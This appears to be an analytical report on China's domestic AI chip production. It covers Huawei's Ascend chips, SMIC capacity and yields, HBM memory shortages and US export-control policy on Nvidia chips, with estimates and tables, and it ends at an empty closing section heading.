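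Huawei's 950DT calculates with 8-bit numbers about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Part of the gap exists because Huawei has to design chips that a Chinese manufacturer can make. Its designs may improve as it learns more from its customers. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on future models.

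Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Like Huawei, it relies on SMIC to manufacture them, according to Tom's Hardware. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate problem than chip design.

### Printing fine circuits with older machines

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest patterns. SMIC can't buy them, so it uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times as long. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they put water between the lens and the wafer, can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure.

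To make a 7-nanometre chip with such a machine, SMIC splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another, which is called multipatterning. Each pass needs its own coating, exposure and etching, and has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The same machines therefore finish fewer wafers a month, and every extra step can ruin more chips. If a process adds 30 steps and each spoils 1% of the chips, 74% survive (0.99³⁰).

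SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that found denser circuits than before, but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip made at SMIC takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a change to the process worked.

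### How many chips on a wafer work

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the yield of a die with area *A* is roughly

*Y* = e^(−*A·D*)

Defects reduce the yield of large dies much more than that of small ones, because one defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. That implies *D* = 0.0026, and the table uses this value for larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

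| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest possible | 800 | 12% | 8 |

These yields are illustrative, but they explain why Huawei made the 950's two dies smaller than those of its predecessor, the 910C. At this defect rate, a wafer of smaller dies contains about twice as much working silicon.

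SMIC may not be the bottleneck for Huawei. On the same figures, making 1.5 million chips with two 950-sized dies each would take 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even if the yield were half what is assumed here, Huawei's AI chips would need only a sixth of that capacity. Liang and Li may still be right about smaller designers, who have to compete with Huawei and with phone processors for SMIC's wafers.

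SMIC reported capacity equal to 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September, according to Tao. That is about 500,000 of the larger wafers used for AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that only about an eighth of this capacity is advanced enough to make AI chips.

### The shortage of memory

To make HBM, a company must thin memory dies to a fraction of a millimetre, run thousands of vertical connections through them and bond them into a stack without cracking or misaligning them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have done this for years, while CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has only begun to expand its production.

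Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or slower kinds of memory.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much HBM China makes. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will support 240,000 950DTs this year. In its model, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch's estimate may therefore be too high.

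Huawei will present its own design for a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). Broker research summarised in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) describes the design as a breakthrough that will benefit the whole Chinese supply chain. But brokers often have an interest in being optimistic about the shares they cover, and a good design doesn't show that a factory can produce millions of stacks.

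Reports about Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, suggest that production is still the problem. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory. If each unit is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, a chip would need 8 to 12 of them, costing $32,000 to $48,000. The memory alone would then cost more than the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a whole 950DT.

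### Packaging

The processor dies and memory sit together on a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. China is stronger at this kind of assembly, because foreign chip companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei will need that strength because it plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and when a package fails, every die and memory stack on it is wasted.

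Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this on phone processors first and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Heat and yield are much harder to manage in a large AI chip than in a phone processor. The first Ascend AI chip to use the method should arrive in 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser dies two years before that.

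### Output in a common unit

Epoch AI measures Huawei's output by multiplying the number of chips it makes by each chip's speed relative to an H100, since a count alone would overstate the output. A 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The table applies this method to Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026. The 910C's figure is Epoch's total minus the figures for the other chips.

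| Chip | Units | Source of the memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's total. But Huawei's total is more than half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Even without foreign chips, Chinese labs would have more compute each year, though American labs would add it much faster.

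About 43% of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory. Without that memory, China could have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and three-quarters of that would have been 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training. Losing the stockpile of foreign memory will therefore reduce training capacity by a larger share than it reduces total output.

These estimates have changed a lot. In September 2025, KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch's current estimate is nearly twice that. Huawei increased its output partly by making smaller dies and using cheaper memory, so a forecast that assumes its designs won't change can easily be too low.

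### What it takes to replace Nvidia's chips

The number of Huawei chips needed to replace an Nvidia chip depends on the work. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.75 times as many as the 2,000 trillion of Huawei's 950DT, but its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who try to account for how the systems perform in practice, estimate that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip for frontier training and three to five for inference.

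The table shows what would replace 100,000 B300s, which would cost about $4 billion at Epoch's price of $40,000 each. The electricity estimates use 2 kilowatts for each B300, or 200 megawatts in total, and 1 kilowatt for each 950DT, including networking and cooling. These per-chip figures are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Comparison | 950DTs needed | Cost of the chips | Power |
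|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 200,000 | $4 billion | 200 MW |
| Inference in practice | 300,000–500,000 | $6–10 billion | 300–500 MW |
| 4-bit calculation | 675,000 | $13.5 billion | 675 MW |
| Frontier training in practice | 800,000–1 million | $16–20 billion | 800–1,000 MW |

Matching the B300s in 4-bit calculation would take an extra 475 megawatts. Over a year of continuous use, that comes to about 4.2 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $300 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both figures are small, since China generates around 10,000 terawatt-hours a year and the extra chips would cost $9.5 billion.

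Supply is the main obstacle. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch estimates for 2026 would together match about 47,000 B300s in 4-bit computing power, and Nvidia makes that many chips in three days.

Nvidia's next generation will widen the gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip, the Rubin, to calculate about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950 by 2027, close to what McGuire projected. Huawei plans to double the 950's speed with the 960, which would bring the ratio back to about nine. CFi.CN says the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and will do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. On paper that would match the H200, months earlier than Huawei had reportedly expected, if the company can get the memory.

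### Huawei's clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. At 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second per chip, a full SuperPoD would do about as much calculation as 17 racks of Nvidia B300s.

Huawei's links between chips are rated at about 1 terabyte a second, close to Nvidia's 0.9. Any two chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed while all the others do the same. In a Huawei SuperPoD, however, data for a distant chip passes through several shared connections, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

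Such a large system could suit a mixture-of-experts model, because an operator can spread the experts over many chips so that each holds only a few. This works well as long as the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but finds too little evidence from real use to conclude that they fully make up for its weaker chips.

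### Running models and training them

Domestic chips already run leading Chinese models. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei hardware, supports DeepSeek V4 Pro on several configurations. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could handle many inference tasks. Although the Global Times is a state newspaper, the claim is plausible because an operator can split inference among small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running.

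The cost of running a model on the chips depends heavily on software, which can matter more than hardware. On one Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

Training is harder, because one failure can hold up the whole cluster. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have more than five failures a day, and the software must recover from each one without losing much work. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

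There is little public evidence of success since then. Feng reported in 2026 that Huawei chips had been used to refine an existing DeepSeek model, which is usually a smaller job than pre-training a new one. Alibaba says it is training the next Qwen on its own chips, and DeepSeek wants to train V5 on Huawei's, but neither model is out.

CFi.CN's brokers go much further, saying that several model developers have confirmed that the 950DT can support training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. This may be true only in the sense that the models fit in memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 40 trillion would need 640 terabytes. A full SuperPoD has about 790 terabytes even with the smaller, 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. That doesn't show that the cluster could train the model in a reasonable time or run for weeks without breaking down.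 A technical report like DeepSeek's for V3, with the number of chips and the hours they ran, would be much better evidence.

The software for Huawei's chips could improve quickly once labs use them at scale. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by fixing problems that frontier labs found, and Chinese labs now have a strong reason to help Huawei in the same way. Epoch AI thinks this could happen but notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

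### Controls on tools and memory

The Netherlands matters most among the American allies that supply China's chip factories. Washington has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML also makes nearly all the world's immersion DUV machines, so SMIC depends on Dutch machines and spare parts for them to make its 7-nanometre chips. SMIC bought many of these machines before the rules tightened.

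Besides tools, Japan supplies much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a factory puts on each wafer. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind used in immersion lithography, as James (2026) reported in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. For now, Chinese factories would still have to import photoresist even if they had a perfect Chinese lithography machine.

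South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the American ban on selling HBM to China. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

The allies' export controls don't fully match. Epoch AI finds that they cover tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips when they come from the American company Lam Research, but not when they come from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond the layers together come mostly from the Dutch company Besi and the Austrian company EV Group, and are not controlled. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. These gaps may help explain why Huawei chose stacking to work around its lack of EUV.

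### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese companies made progress on lithography in 2026. In July, ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that a state-backed Shanghai company had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines for SMIC and two other chipmakers. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. In June, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

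The forecast may still be right. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna and reported that it had delivered five machines, which factories were still testing. Five machines are far from commercial scale. James's article predicts that the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometre work will arrive in 2038, because multipatterning requires much more accurate alignment than printing a 28-nanometre pattern once.

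Another Shanghai company, SMEE, says that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines for wafer factories are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That would protect SMEE from most foreign bans, but one missing component can stop production, and the remaining foreign ones are likely to be the hardest to make.

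Domestic DUV machines would let SMIC expand and make it less vulnerable if the Dutch stopped servicing its equipment, but it needs EUV machines to print finer circuits than it can now. Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* thought China was about where ASML had been in 2004. Chipmakers first used ASML's EUV machines in mass production in 2019, so at the same speed China would reach mass production around 2040. It will probably be faster, because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it before, but to reach mass production by 2030 it would have to do in about four years what took ASML 15.

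### Whether the controls sped up self-reliance

Chan and others say American pressure greatly intensified China's effort to make its own chips. That effort began long before the broad American export rules of October 2022. A 2015 plan aimed to meet 70% of the country's chip needs with domestic production by 2025. The main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (up 47%) and 344 billion in 2024 (up 69%).

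That is some acceleration, but less than the argument implies. It is also hard to date the start of American pressure, because Washington had already put Huawei on the Entity List when the fund raised its second round. Local governments and the companies themselves also invest heavily, and their spending may have risen more or less than the fund's.

The controls had a clearer effect on demand. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 36% in a year. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) attributes this partly to a captive Chinese market. In the third quarter, 90.8% of SMIC's revenue came from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Industry observers told Ma that the shift to domestic chips was now irreversible, whatever Washington did.

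Most of the Chinese factories' business is in older kinds of chip. Hsiao (2026) argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that the factories' results show they can make money on these chips, but have not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measurement or the most advanced chips.

The record on advanced chips fits a slowdown better. SMIC was making a simple 7-nanometre chip by July 2022, three months before the broad controls. Four years later, its best mass-produced process is denser but still in the 7-nanometre class, while TSMC has moved to 3 and 2 nanometres. Huawei's early growth also relied on its stock of TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis estimated, according to The Decoder, that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. At two dies per chip, the TSMC stock was enough for both years' shipments.

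HBM is the best evidence that the controls speed up Chinese production. CXMT is expanding production sixfold in the year that the stockpile runs out. If Huawei could still buy from Samsung, CXMT would have fewer customers, but Huawei would have better memory and more of it. So far the controls have probably given Chinese suppliers more business and left Chinese labs with less compute. For self-reliance to make up for that loss, Chinese production would have to grow much larger than it would have without the controls, and remain larger for years.

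### When domestic supply might catch up

None of the quantified forecasts has China matching Nvidia's output by 2030, but they make very different assumptions about what will limit it.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2028 | Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, and CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to it | About 1 million H100-equivalents, 1% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI, 2028, with smuggling | Huawei also smuggles ten times as much HBM | About 11 million, 11% of Nvidia's output |
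| Epoch AI, 2030, optimistic | China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM | 12–18 million, 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| SemiAnalysis, from 2025 | SMIC uses all its advanced capacity for Ascends, with enough memory | Tens of millions of dies a year |

The 20 million dies in SemiAnalysis's forecast would make only 10 million chips like the 950, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. The smuggling case is meant as an extreme. Epoch AI estimated that so much memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost around $300 billion or more.

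Epoch's forecast for Chinese HBM somewhat understates what China could make alone, because it leaves out chips with cheaper memory, which account for most of the domestic total in 2026. The trend is more encouraging for China, with Nvidia's lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM falling from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. If the lead kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up around 2041. The optimistic case for 2030 implies a much faster rise, but depends on China building memory factories on a scale that even favourable analysts don't expect.

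CXMT's HBM production is the most useful figure to watch. Epoch's model puts it at 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If CXMT is near 100,000 by then, with good yields, the forecast for 2028 is too low. If it is still near 30,000, Huawei will struggle even to maintain its 2026 output of chips fit for training. Teardowns of the 960DT will also help, because they can identify who made the memory. So will the price of HBM3E in China, which should fall if domestic supply is growing.

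After 2028, SMIC's yield and density may matter more than memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to nine times. More memory would then help Huawei less unless SMIC could also supply more processing power. It would be an early sign that SMIC can do so if it accepted more Chinese immersion lithography machines for its 7-nanometre lines rather than its 28-nanometre ones.

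## Whether governments will keep the controls in place

Chinese labs won't need smuggled chips or better domestic ones if the US government lets companies sell them American chips. Since January 2025 Washington has reversed its policy on AI chips several times. Controls quickly lead to lost sales and Chinese retaliation, but nobody can directly observe their benefit, which is to delay Chinese AI. Reversals are also easy, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its chip rules without advance notice or public comment.

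### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy advanced chips with few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. Most other countries would have had a basic quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies and governments could have gotten more. Officials hoped the rule would keep Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

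In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that chipmakers and American partners and allies had protested. Poland, a NATO member, was among the countries with a quota.

BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but took 18 months to produce anything like a replacement. On November 19, 2026, it formally removed most of the rule and added a licence requirement for just five countries, a narrower response to the problem the quotas were meant to solve. Nobody has published a count of the chips that reached Chinese users in the meantime.

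### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the October 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. According to Nvidia, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in 2024, and Reuters reported that the company had another 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

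Three months later, officials assured Nvidia that they would grant the licences, although the H20 was as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning the rare-earth magnets that China had been holding back. He also told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

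Nvidia then sold hardly any H20s, with sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. On July 31 China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

### The H200

In October 2025 Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea and said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and would pay the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

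The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on January 15, 2026. BIS would now consider license applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" but did not explain how selling chips to China would help.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 TPP, but Blackwell chips do not, at 36,000 or more. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many units as American customers have. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese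 company could now get a licence more easily for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia.

Washington cleared about ten companies to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But in July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

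Beijing was holding up the H200 shipments. China's main planning agency has to approve each purchase (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). The first sizeable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, arrived only in the summer. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

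The table estimates how much different numbers of H200s would shorten China's lag, using the formula that relates compute to the lag. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates as fast as an H100. Adding *n* million H200s to China's stock of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents eventually shortens the lag by ln(1 + *n*/1.7) / ln 15 years.

| | H200s | Months off the lag |
|---|---|---|
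| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 4.5 |
| Maximum under the reported US allowances | 1 million | 2.0 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | 1.3 |
| Beijing's reported limit | under 200,000 | under 0.5 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October, at $30,000 each | 80,000 | 0.2 |

These are averages for the whole country, and a single lab that received 100,000 chips would gain much more. But the sales that went through gained China about a week, compared with the two months that Washington was willing to allow. Beijing caused most of that difference.

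### The halt in November 2026

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25. She did not say why or whether shipments would resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia likely stopped the sales in part because Beijing's import restrictions left it little to gain from adding to the stockpile in Hong Kong. U.S. politics likely also played a part. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. He was back in charge before he testified in December. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) linked the affair to closer scrutiny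 of Nvidia's China sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia also introduced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security on the day of Kress's announcement.

The halt did not tighten the American controls. BIS had not withdrawn the January policy as of early December, so Nvidia could resume sales under its licences without a new rule. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the main obstacle to moving the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong to mainland data centres is Beijing's refusal to let them in.

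### Nvidia's sales and China's rare earths

Nvidia's lobbying helps explain why Washington kept loosening the rules. Huang spent months pressing for the H200 decision, and in April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The government also has a financial incentive to approve sales, because it takes a quarter of the revenue. On $2.4 billion, that is $600 million, which is tiny beside the federal budget, but the Treasury forgoes its share whenever BIS refuses a licence.

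Rare earths probably mattered more. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and drones, and China processes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, carmakers outside China were stopping production lines for lack of magnets. The H20 reversal followed in July, and Lutnick linked it to rare earths.

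The pattern repeated that autumn. BIS issued its rule on companies half-owned by a firm on the Entity List in late September. In October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material and singled out advanced chips for special review. In November the two sides suspended these measures for a year, and the H200 decision came in December. No official has said that the H200 was part of that bargain, so the evidence for a link is mainly the timing.

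Beijing's controls on magnets do damage faster than other governments' controls on chips. A magnet shortage can close a car factory in a month, and the cause is obvious. Chip controls may delay a Chinese model by a few months, but experts will still disagree about the cause of the delay years later. A president under pressure will therefore find it easier to lift chip controls than to endure a magnet shortage. Beijing's advantage should shrink as other countries build mines and magnet factories, but this takes years.

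### When Beijing does the controls' work

Beijing is willing to let in some American chips. In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That would allow American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Regulators also wanted most of the licensed H200s to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

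Chinese companies want many more chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no special permission from Washington. The order's list price was over $35 billion. If each card were about as fast as an H20, which has 15% of an H200's processing speed, the order would match the processing speed of roughly 450,000 H200s. The cards may be poorly suited to training, and Beijing may block them. In September 2025 it told companies to stop buying an earlier Nvidia card of this kind. But the order could bring in more computing power than all the licensed H200s sold so far.

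Supporters of export controls can't rely on Beijing's restrictions lasting. Chinese officials can lift them whenever labs need the chips more than Huawei needs the customers, and American controls would matter most at that point. If Beijing approved the chips stocked in Hong Kong after a Chinese lab had fallen badly behind, Washington would have to decide quickly whether to stop a sale it had already licensed.

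### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

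Control over its AI models gives Beijing much less leverage than control over rare earths does. American labs don't need China's closed models, and nobody can take back weights that are already public. Beijing could make it harder for American companies to get the next Kimi or DeepSeek model, which would inconvenience the many that build on Chinese open weights. But while a carmaker has to stop production without rare-earth magnets, these companies could switch to an American open model a few months behind.

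The draft could do more to restrain China's own labs. Z.ai earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own hardware, and might need permission to do that abroad. A lab that rents chips abroad also has to send its model there. If the final text treats that as an overseas deployment, a company like Moonshot could need a Chinese licence to move its weights to Europe, while its European host would need an American licence to supply the chips. Beijing could approve such transfers routinely, and probably will for most models, since it has publicly committed itself to open-source AI.

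### Bills in Congress

Congress could make the controls harder to reverse by writing them into law. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same push included the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on detecting diverted chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called the push a new escalation in the technology rivalry. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

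Tim Scott, whose banking committee is responsible for export controls, was the last obstacle to combining the measures. He first backed the chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). At a hearing that day, he told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (transcript published by Hendrix). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills and expected to release the text within days.

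The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of December 5 neither chamber had voted on the combined text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill is the best available way to get the controls passed, but leaders can still drop provisions at the last moment. The Senate's 2025 defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but the final version omitted it.

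Even if the ban passes intact, it would put into law a restriction that already exists, since BIS doesn't license Blackwell sales to China now. A president could then not trade the restriction away at a summit. The H200 would remain available case by case. If the ban took effect in December 2026 and Congress did not renew it, it could expire in mid-2028. Blackwell will be an old generation by then, and Nvidia could make the same argument for selling it that it made for the H200.

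The House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026 to extend export controls to chips used through the cloud, as Tao notes. BIS has since restricted such access by rule, but a law would give it firmer authority if a data-centre company sued. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

### Allied governments

Washington's allies lose sales to China and risk Chinese retaliation by keeping the controls, but unlike the United States, they have no frontier labs comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic that would benefit if Chinese AI advanced more slowly. Washington will also find it harder to ask the Netherlands to give up sales of chip-making machines while Nvidia ships H200s to China under a licence that brings in money for the US Treasury.

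In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing risks to Europe's supply of basic chips. Beijing retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and within two months the Dutch suspended the order. The chips were simple and cheap, so Beijing could hurt Europe without a lead in technology.

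The controls are difficult for South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China. In 2025 BIS withdrew the companies' standing permission to bring American equipment into those factories, then replaced it with licences they must renew each year. The companies can keep operating, but the US government can demand more at each renewal, which also gives China a reason to complain.

The MATCH Act would put similar pressure on allies over equipment. It could close gaps in the controls, but a policy that allies accept only under threat may not survive a change of government in the Netherlands or South Korea. Allies' objections already helped to end the Diffusion Rule. They would have less reason to resist if the United States stopped making exceptions for its own companies.

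### Stop-and-go controls or flexible licences

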